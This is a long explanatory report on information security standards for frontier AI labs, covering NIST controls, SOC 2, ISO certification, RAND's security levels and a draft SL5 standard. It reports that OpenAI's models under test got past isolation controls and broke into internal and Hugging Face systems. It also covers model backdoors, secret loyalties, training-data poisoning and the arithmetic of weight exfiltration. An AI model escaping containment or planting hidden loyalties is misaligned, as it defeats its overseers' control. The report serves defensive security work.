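# Information security standards for frontier AI labs and their suppliers

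## What frontier AI labs protect and how security standards work

Information security means keeping information and computer systems secret, unaltered and available to the people who need them. Information security standards are written descriptions of how an organisation should do this, often with rules for checking that it has. A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Labs depend on suppliers, which are outside companies or projects whose people, data, software, hardware or facilities they use. A break-in at a supplier can expose a lab's secrets even if nobody breaks into the lab itself.

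Most of the standards in use at labs today come from standards bodies and accountants, who wrote them for government agencies, cloud services and ordinary businesses. Many of these organizations worry most about customer records and downtime. A lab has those worries too, but its most valuable possession is a set of files that a thief can copy and use without the lab's help.

### The assets

Those files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on US government readiness for AI-related threats, quotes the research institute RAND as saying that weights deserve special attention because they combine the computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements that went into training, and a thief may get the use of all three at a tiny fraction of the cost. *AI Security Priorities*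 (2026) adds that many of a model's safeguards, such as limits on what it will help with, are in the weights themselves. A thief can therefore try to train the safeguards away, and the lab cannot switch off the stolen copy or monitor what it does.

Algorithmic know-how includes training recipes, design choices and the results of failed experiments. It is harder to protect because it is held in people's memories as well as in documents and chat messages. Disk encryption does not prevent an engineer from sharing what they remember about which methods worked.

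An attacker may also alter a model instead of stealing it. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes model poisoning as deliberate corruption that makes a model behave wrongly, introduces bias, degrades its performance or plants a hidden backdoor. The lab then distributes the corrupted model to its customers. Protecting a model's integrity means being able to show that nobody has altered the weights, training data or code without permission.

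Labs have recently gained another kind of secret, the discoveries their models make. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed findings at leading AI companies threaten widely used encryption. Someone who stole those findings would not need the model to exploit them.

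| Asset | What an attacker gains | Suppliers that touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | Cloud and data-centre operators, makers of chips and servers, companies that host the model for customers, outside testers with deep access |
| Algorithmic know-how | A cheaper route to a comparable model | Providers of chat, document and email services, contractors, recruiters, research partners |
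| Training data | Material for a rival model, personal data, clues to the training recipe | Data-labelling firms and their freelancers, data licensors, storage providers |
| Code | The training method in working form, and flaws to exploit | Code-hosting services, open-source projects, makers of coding tools |
| Integrity of models | Hidden influence over everyone who uses the model | Data-labelling firms, open-source projects, platforms for sharing models and datasets, hardware makers |
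| Undisclosed discoveries | Attack methods with no defence in place yet | Communication and storage providers, outside researchers who check the results |

### The attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the strongest states, and matches a security level to each. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times investigation into how the companies are responding to the threat from states. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and uses turnstiles and tent-like enclosures to close off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit.

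Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. Many ordinary defences do little against it because insiders log in with valid credentials. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, wrote that it has been targeted by "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more of them. Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

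Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in or obtaining its weights. They do this through distillation, which means training their own model on the other model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the answers leave through the same channel that serves paying customers.

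The newest threat on the list is the lab's own software. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models, running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent under test resembles an insider because it already works inside the lab's systems, but the lab can't screen it through job interviews and reference checks.

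The strength of the labs' defences is disputed, though there is less dispute about whether they could stop the most capable attackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports on a Financial Times story from December 2026 in which security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels. That level is enough to stop criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic rejected the way the newspaper presented the assessments. Yet its own August risk report, as quoted by Faisal, treats sophisticated insiders as "out of scope", along with state attackers who chain together new zero-days (software flaws the maker does not yet know about).

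### Has anyone stolen a leading lab's weights?

As of early December 2026, no lab or government seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of closed weights, meaning weights the company keeps to itself. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, mentions no such theft in its list of key developments since January 2025, though the list does include the use of AI in real cyberattacks.

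The lack of known thefts is fairly weak reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab may not notice that its weights have been stolen. Intelligence services do not announce their successes, and a company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The clean record could reflect good security, undetected theft, or attackers who have so far found distillation cheaper.

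Weights have leaked without anyone breaking into the company that trained the model. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta was sharing with approved researchers, appeared on a public forum about a week after release. In January 2024, the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee at one of its early-access customers had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases, someone outside the company already had a legitimate copy, and the company's internal controls could not restrict what that person did with it.

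### What the word "standard" covers

When a lab announces that it meets a standard, it could mean several different things, depending on the type of standard. A catalogue of controls is a long list of specific technical and organisational safeguards, called controls, from which an organisation picks. A risk framework describes the results an organisation should aim for and leaves the choice of safeguards open.

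Certification is a statement by an accredited body that an organisation meets a written standard. An attestation report is an accountant's signed opinion on an organisation's description of its own controls. Both require an audit, in which people independent of those who run the controls examine whether they exist and work. A company can also commission an audit that leads to neither, such as one reported privately to its board.

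An audit needs access as well as independence. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the December assessments without access to the company's internal systems. If so, the assessments are informed outside judgements, which may well be right, but nobody can test from outside whether a particular security control works.

Six documents and schemes come up often in discussions of lab security. Two are from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body.

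NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and sub-controls, covering subjects from passwords to power cables. US federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and other organisations may choose to. NIST groups the controls into baselines for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, gives assessors a procedure for checking each control. The agency that owns a system arranges the assessment and decides how often to repeat it, and NIST does not issue a certificate.

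The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a risk framework, now in version 2.0 (February 2024), that groups desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Organisations generally score themselves, as often as they choose, and no official body checks the result. NIST also publishes a separate AI Risk Management Framework, which *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts for developers of the largest models. The profile covers weight protection under one of the framework's many subcategories and suppliers under another, which suggests that theft is a small part of general AI risk management.

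ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard that sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to manage its security. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company must record which apply and justify leaving out the rest. An accredited certification body audits the company before issuing a certificate, returns every year for a smaller check, and repeats the full audit every three years.

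The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants maintains SOC 2. A company describes a system and its controls, and an independent accounting firm judges the controls against the institute's criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, while those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and customers usually expect a new one each year. A SOC 2 report gives the accounting firm's opinion and is not a certification, though people often call it one. The company normally shows it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

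FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. In its traditional route, an accredited outside assessor tests the service against a baseline of controls drawn from SP 800-53, then retests some of those controls each year, while the provider reports vulnerabilities monthly. A newer route, 20x, which the programme began piloting in 2025, relies more on automated evidence.

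ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management-system approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. Auditors check whether the company has an AI policy, assesses how its systems affect people, and manages data and models throughout their life cycle. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate runs on a three-year cycle with yearly checks. The standard mainly covers responsible development and use, so a lab could be certified with mediocre defences against theft.

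Other sectors have schemes of their own, such as CMMC for American defence contractors and Cyber Essentials in Britain.

A company helps decide which of its systems an ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 or FedRAMP assessment covers. The scope is therefore the first thing to check on a certificate, because a lab can legitimately earn one for the service it sells to businesses even if the assessment excludes the research computers that hold its next model.

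### One control from catalogue to audit

A lab that wants to prevent any one person from copying model weights can use AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", an optional extension of the access enforcement control in NIST SP 800-53. It requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, which the organisation specifies. NIST did not include it in any of the three baselines, so an organisation could fully meet the high-impact baseline and still let one administrator copy all the weights.

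If the lab fills in the blank with "copying weights to removable drives", an engineer can still send the weights to an outside cloud account on a single approval, or none, without breaking the rule. A better entry would cover any copy, export or decryption outside the machines that train or run the model. It would also cover backups and checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, because an old checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model.

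One workable design keeps the model weights encrypted and has a key service release the decryption key only after two named people, neither of them the requester, have signed the request with hardware tokens. The permission expires after a few hours, and every request goes into a log that the storage administrators cannot edit. Training and serving customers require constant access to the weights, and no human can approve each read. The lab must therefore let its machines load the weights while stopping people and AI agents from using those machines to copy them out. It must also require a second signature for any change to the approval rule, because an administrator who could lower the number of approvers from two to one alone would defeat the rule's purpose.

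SP 800-53A gives an assessor three ways to check a control: examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test the mechanism. A copy made without approval won't appear in the approval records, so a careful auditor would start with the storage system's log of reads and transfers, draw a sample, and check that two different people approved each one beforehand. The auditor would then ask an engineer to attempt a copy with only one approval, and would find out who can change the approval rule and the log.

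Whether any of this happens depends on the scheme. Under SOC 2 Type 2, an accountant would test a sample of copies from across the whole period, but only if the lab had listed two-person approval among its controls. The annex to ISO/IEC 27001 has a broader control on separating conflicting duties, which a lab could meet without two-person approval. The Cybersecurity Framework includes an outcome on managing access permissions, and the lab would assess itself against it.

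### NIST's overlays for AI systems

An overlay adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a particular use by adding or changing requirements. It can fill in blanks like the one in AC-3(2), or add controls that the baselines omit. In August 2025, NIST published a plan for a series of AI overlays to SP 800-53. Pillitteri and Vassilev, who presented the plan for NIST, started from the view that controls for AI systems will mostly resemble those for other software. Their method is to pick a use of AI, assess its risks, choose and adjust controls, and look for gaps in what the organisation already does. For model poisoning, they suggested familiar measures, including minimal access rights, control over configuration changes, integrity checks and supply-chain controls.

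Progress has been slow. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) proposed an introductory volume and four overlays, covering predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It intended to issue drafts of the introduction and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed no public draft of any overlay when it was updated on 20 October. The update also announced the project's new name, changed from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems after an executive order of 29 September required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A companion effort to apply the Cybersecurity Framework to AI has reached only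 a preliminary draft, which NIST (2025) released in December 2025.

The outline's entry for AC-6, the control on least privilege, shows the level of detail to expect. NIST keeps the requirement as it is and adds a useful but modest clarification that least privilege should apply to models and automated pipelines as well as human users. The outline also assumes that the AI system is of moderate impact, though NIST has said it will revisit that assumption. NIST reserves the high category for breaches with severe or catastrophic effects, and the weights of a frontier model arguably belong there. The controls NIST was considering for the predictive overlay include access enforcement and a measure against smuggling data out of a network, but not dual authorization.

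The predictive overlay is for organisations that use AI to sort CVs or forecast when a machine will break down, so labs have more reason to wait for the overlay for AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developer overlay as a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to two earlier NIST documents, one on developing AI models securely and a draft on preventing their misuse. The first document already identifies which parts of a model are critical for security. NIST says the mapping could benefit developers, "resources pending".

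## RAND's five security levels

NIST has not yet drafted its overlay for AI developers. For now, the closest thing labs have to a shared measure of security is a five-level scale from RAND (2024). In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) tried to work out what a lab would have to do to stop progressively stronger attackers from stealing its weights. They left out most other security problems, including poisoned training data, outages, and customers who misuse a model through the ordinary interface.

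The team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two insider-threat specialists. The team listed ways to steal weights, asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, and then sorted safeguards into levels based on the answers.

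### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls an attacker's resources its operational capacity (OC) and defines five classes by staff, time and money.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
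| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

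Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3 because a disgruntled researcher already has a login but lacks the category's million-dollar budget and ten-person team. Nevo and colleagues grouped insiders with crime syndicates because they judged that defending against either takes similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, differ mostly in how much priority a state gives the operation. According to RAND, the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest priorities. Both classes assume a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A lab would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government if that government were willing to use force.

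### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

An attack vector is a route an attacker can take to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

The experts then scored how likely each vector was to work for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights.

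| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure that the victim builds into its own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers that hold the victim's data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
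| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Across the full list, amateurs have a better than 20% chance of succeeding with ten vectors, and a top-priority state operation has a better than 80% chance with twenty. Nine vectors score above 1 only for states, but the report's main text gives the count as eight and its summary gives it as "about a dozen", so the numbers are best treated as approximate.

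RAND places each safeguard at the lowest level where the matching attacker scores above 1, with adjustments for overlapping defences. The rule therefore treats an attack with up to a 20% chance of success as infeasible, which understates the risk when attackers can try again. If an attack has a 10% chance of working and a state makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, but it does not specify how many attempts a lab at each level should expect to survive.

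### What a lab must do at each level

Each security level (SL) corresponds to one class of attacker, and a lab must meet all the lower levels to reach a higher one. The main safeguards are as follows.

| Level | Should stop | Protecting the weights | Staff, suppliers and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Encryption, access for relevant staff only, an access log, multifactor login | Security training for new staff, a check on the reputation of important software, a yearly internal review |
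| SL2 | OC2 | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, hardware login keys, a log that nobody can edit | Review of every new vendor, penetration testing by an outside firm, a response team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | OC3 | A few central copies, interfaces that hinder copying, several people's approval for each full copy | Background checks, an insider threat programme, suppliers as secure as the lab, an elite outside red team, two independent layers of defence |
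| SL4 | OC4 | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | A security team of about 100, vetting of investors, records of how software was built, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5 | Complete network isolation, or special hardware that cannot output the weights | Armed guards, nobody alone with the system, only exceptionally trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

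A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Confidential computing decrypts the weights inside a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code. An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if all the others fail.

RAND words the goal for SL5 more cautiously than the goals for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers.

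RAND borrows from established standards at the higher levels. SL3 includes the safeguards in NIST SP 800-171, which covers contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and those in CMMC Level 3. SL4 adds controls matching FedRAMP's High baseline, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information. A lab needs to have these controls in place but doesn't need to be certified under the standards. If a lab's website advertises FedRAMP High approval, that would satisfy only one item on the long SL4 list.

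RAND's controls on copying model weights go further than NIST's baselines, which leave out dual authorisation. At SL3, several people must approve each full copy of the weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and no more than 20 people may be able to make one. Everyone else works through restricted interfaces. One option lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data can come out.

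RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. A thief could compress the weights or take only part of them, so RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real size, which cuts the time to about eight years. RAND also suggests limiting the quota to, for example, 50 accounts. Together, 50 people could remove 600 GB a year, which is 60 times the limit recommended in the same passage, a total below 1% of the model's size, or 10 GB.

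### One poisoned library, five levels

RAND cites the backdoor in xz, a compression library that comes with most Linux systems, as an example of an attack through code that an organisation builds on. The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating slow remote logins on a test machine. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's volunteer maintainer. Most labs depend on thousands of such projects.

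A lab at SL1 checks whether software has a good reputation and whether trusted organisations use it. The xz library would have passed this check easily. At SL2, the security team also reviews each new vendor, but a volunteer project like xz has no security department to fill in a questionnaire. Encryption and hardware login keys would at least make an intruder's next step harder.

At SL3, the lab keeps an inventory of all its software, so it can find every infected machine within hours of a warning. It must also confirm that any supplier whose code could reach sensitive material is about as secure as the lab itself, a requirement that a volunteer working alone would struggle to meet. It is more realistic to use as little outside code as possible near the weights and to have an independent second layer of defence.

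A lab at SL4 runs only approved programs and requires a verifiable record of how each one was built. RAND warns that such a record does not show whether the code itself is malicious, and an attacker who has become a trusted maintainer can release malicious code through the proper process. The hardware limit on outgoing data restricts how much such code can steal. RAND suggests a yearly limit of 5% of the weights' size. These software requirements are hard to meet because popular machine-learning platforms have so many dependencies that they would probably fail an SL4 review, and the lab would have to secure or replace them.

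At SL5, the lab writes its own software or gets it from an exceptionally reliable source, and its network is isolated so that a backdoor cannot communicate with whoever planted it. Measures at the lower levels are mostly meant to keep malicious code out, while those at the higher levels are designed on the assumption that some will get in and must be stopped from sending data out.

### Levels for algorithmic know-how

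Limits on outgoing data protect model weights because weights are enormous, but they don't stop someone from leaking an idea. RAND's example of a slow connection for SL3, 400 KB an hour, could carry about 65,000 words of plain text in that time, and a valuable training trick may take only a few sentences to describe.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to this kind of knowledge, or "algorithmic insights". These insights are valuable because they let a company do more with its computing power. For language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Unlike a stolen model, which can be used immediately, a stolen insight helps only a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. However, it can improve every model that thief trains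 afterwards.

The team held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and identified 44 attack vectors. The experts rated threats from people, such as staff who say too much at conferences or parties, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, the 2024 scores for model weights rated bribery as infeasible for both OC1 and OC2. The researchers found little sign that the most valuable insights are harder to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

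The five insight security levels (ISLs) use the same classes of attacker and add to the protection of weights. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people know the whole recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard ISL1 and ISL2 as ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of data, an insider threat programme and separated networks. ISL4 and ISL5 would require shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

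A lab can aim for different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. This may be a sensible compromise, since researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, and ISL4 would interfere with that every day. It also means that a company's claim to meet SL4 might not cover its training methods.

### Protecting models from backdoors

A saboteur, unlike a thief, needs to get something in rather than out. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) noted in *AI Integrity* that no framework like RAND's set security levels for model integrity, and they set out to start filling that gap.

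Banerjee and Aarne start by grading the attacks. Sabotage makes a model less capable, and ordinary performance tests should usually catch it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, and it comes in three degrees. The first, political bias, is fairly easy to detect. The second, a basic backdoor, is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when given a trigger phrase. The third and most serious is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's interests in many situations without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models could not scheme in this way but might soon be able to.

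An attacker may need only a small number of malicious documents to plant a backdoor in a model. The paper cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed barely changed with model size in that range, though frontier models are much larger. An attacker can put such documents on the public web and wait for a lab to collect them. Isolating the network does not prevent this attack if the lab itself brings the documents in with its training data.

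Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence:

- secure infrastructure, with strict access rules and tamper-proof logs
- audits of where training data came from and whether anyone has poisoned it
- tests of the finished model's behaviour and inspection of its weights
- monitoring that blocks harmful actions even if the model is compromised

RAND's levels help mainly with infrastructure. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and the lab regularly compares its security software with a protected master copy. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights must wait, for example 24 hours, so that others can object. These measures would not reveal a backdoor that the model learned from its training data. A high level on RAND's scale is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of backdoors, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves describe the other three defences as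 underdeveloped.

### How far to trust the levels

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of break-ins at labs at different security levels, and there are too few labs for such a comparison to show much. RAND provides hundreds of real cases in which attackers used the vectors on its list. These cases show that the threats are real, but not that the SL3 safeguards would stop an OC3 team.

The scale depends on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed more about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. Most experts scored only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes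 the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

The experts gave distillation a 2 for standard state operations, which already looks low because US agencies have since warned of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The comparison isn't exact, because RAND scored progress towards stealing or mimicking a model, and the companies may have copied only some abilities. RAND had also marked distillation as a threat that could change very rapidly. It did not mark finding new software flaws this way, though AI systems have since become much better at it.

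Labs could test the lower levels. RAND specifies staff, time and budget for each class of attacker, so a lab could give ten experienced attackers a million dollars and several months to try to reach the weights. If they succeeded, the lab could not justify claiming SL3. Their failure would be decent but limited evidence, since another team might have succeeded. No lab can hire 1,000 people with decades of secret access behind them, so a claim to SL5 will always depend more on argument than on testing.

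Critics with experience of formal security schemes argue that documents of this kind wrongly equate enforcing a policy with being secure, because a company can follow every written rule and still lose its weights by a route no rule covers. They also expect companies to resist expensive requirements such as isolated networks, adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. Some doubt that any lab could protect a file in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years.

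Nevo and colleagues warn that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's actual needs, and they describe their benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Some of the details support this caution. One SL5 item requires Security Level 6 under FIPS 140-3, but that American standard for encryption hardware has only four levels. The abbreviation "SL" can also mislead, because the ISA/IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems use SL1 to SL4 with different meanings.

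RAND argues for defining levels because a lab's security affects the public. If each company decides privately what "secure" means, outsiders cannot compare them. Some labs had already named the attackers they planned to resist without specifying the necessary safeguards. RAND also defines each level by the attackers it stops, so a lab that implements every measure listed for SL3 but loses its weights to a crime syndicate had not reached SL3.

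That answer is fair in principle, but it helps little before a theft, when outsiders have only the list to go on. The list is much more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving strength, because a lab with no insider threat programme is not at SL3, but a programme can exist and still be poor.

The engineering for SL5, the top level, looks more feasible than it did in 2024, when RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and that developing some of the necessary measures might take five years. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that uses one-way data links and mathematically verified protocols to protect models while they run, and says that operators could build it now with proven technology. The design requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and the paper recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency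 response. It is unclear whether a company that updates its products every few weeks would accept these restrictions.

### Where the labs stand

No official body awards these levels, so any level publicly attributed to a lab is an estimate. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues listed urgent measures that frontier labs had not yet fully put in place, including insider threat programmes, fewer people with access, and interfaces that resist copying. These measures all belong to SL3, which suggests that the labs as a group had not reached that level. The researchers interviewed senior staff at the companies but did not publish a level for any company.

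*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, put its fictional leading lab at SL2 in early 2026. The writers based this estimate on their judgement of where the industry was heading, without inspecting any company.

RAND's own estimate, the latest, was reported in December 2026 and put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. It is the most informative of the three, despite Anthropic's objection about access, because it names specific companies and comes from the institute that designed the scale. But it does not rule out SL2 or even SL1.

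Other evidence also points to the lower part of that range. RAND's description of OC3 includes a senior member of the research team who steals from the lab, but Anthropic's August risk report treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope, so Anthropic is not claiming to meet all of SL3. OpenAI failed to contain its own models during cybersecurity tests. Its account does not show that anyone could have removed the weights, but the models were roughly equivalent to insiders, whom a lab at SL3 should be able to contain.

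A single level for a whole company also hides differences in security between settings. RAND considered five settings in which labs need to protect models: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and installation at another organisation. A lab may protect its training computers to SL3 while a partner hosts the same weights at SL2, so a thief could steal them from the partner without having to defeat the lab's stronger security.

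## The draft SL5 standard

RAND's list for SL5 sets goals, but a lab could not give it to a builder or a chip maker as a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first detailed attempt at a specification, a preliminary version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

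About 100 technical specialists took part in the work, including security engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data-centre operators. A second group of senior security people from the industry steered it. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse the contents. Lab staff helped shape the draft, but their involvement does not commit their employers to following it.

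The draft is designed to defend against RAND's OC5 attackers, who have 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a model is worth more to its owner as a researcher inside the company than as a product. The design depends heavily on this premise, because the protected network has no connection to the outside world and a lab could not serve paying customers from it. The lab decides which models are capable enough to be "covered models", the ones that need SL5 protection, and it has a commercial reason to set the threshold high.

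The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A lab would start now on whatever takes years, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and could then switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force's page about the project, gives three to six months. A thief who copies the weights during the switch would still have them afterward, so to get the full benefit, a lab would have to decide to switch before it trains the model it wants to protect.

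### A network inside a network

The SL5 Network is the larger of the draft's two protected areas. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains the weight enclaves, which are smaller networks that hold the covered models and every machine with direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, running the models and studying their inner workings all take place in an enclave.

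Suppose a researcher wants the lab's best model to test a new training method. The researcher sits at a wired terminal in a secured room and sends the request to an enclave, where the model writes the code for an experiment. The code leaves the enclave through a deliberately slow link and runs on machines in the wider SL5 Network, in a confined environment with few privileges. The experiment never gets direct access to the covered model's weights.

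Enclaves run only code that the lab has tested and signed. A digital signature lets a machine check that nobody has changed the code since the lab approved it. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves and allows unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the network. This is a reasonable compromise for protecting weights, but it leaves much of the lab's research code and algorithmic know-how in the less restricted part of the network, where protection depends on the air gap, the buildings and staff vetting.

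The SL5 Network can include several data centres and offices. Each link between sites passes through two encryptors in series, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Both encryptors must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. Enclaves may not connect to each other directly. To move a model between enclaves, a lab has to transport the weights on encrypted drives.

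A network that sends its traffic hundreds of miles between cities is air-gapped only in a loose sense, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any encryption equipment can secure such links against a leading state. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) adds to this doubt by reporting that unreleased AI models have since found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. The draft requires encryptors from different makers, but they may use the same algorithm, in which case the second adds little protection against a flaw in that algorithm. A later version could easily require different algorithms too.

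### How slow the exit has to be

Hardware limits how much data the link out of each enclave can carry per second. An intruder who steals an administrator's password cannot raise this limit through software, and the limit works even if nobody notices the intrusion. This approach depends on the weights being far larger than any legitimate output from the model.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days. If the thief needs only a tenth of the file, as RAND advises labs to assume, the theft would take a little over nine days at the slower rate.

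Thiergart and colleagues do not set a limit on the rate of outbound data. Control SC-7(10) lets each lab choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and an appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question. One lab could choose a gigabit per second and another a kilobit per second, and both could claim to follow the control. RAND's suggestion for SL4, a yearly total of 5% of the weights' size, gives a rough idea of a strict limit. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 12.7 kilobits per second.

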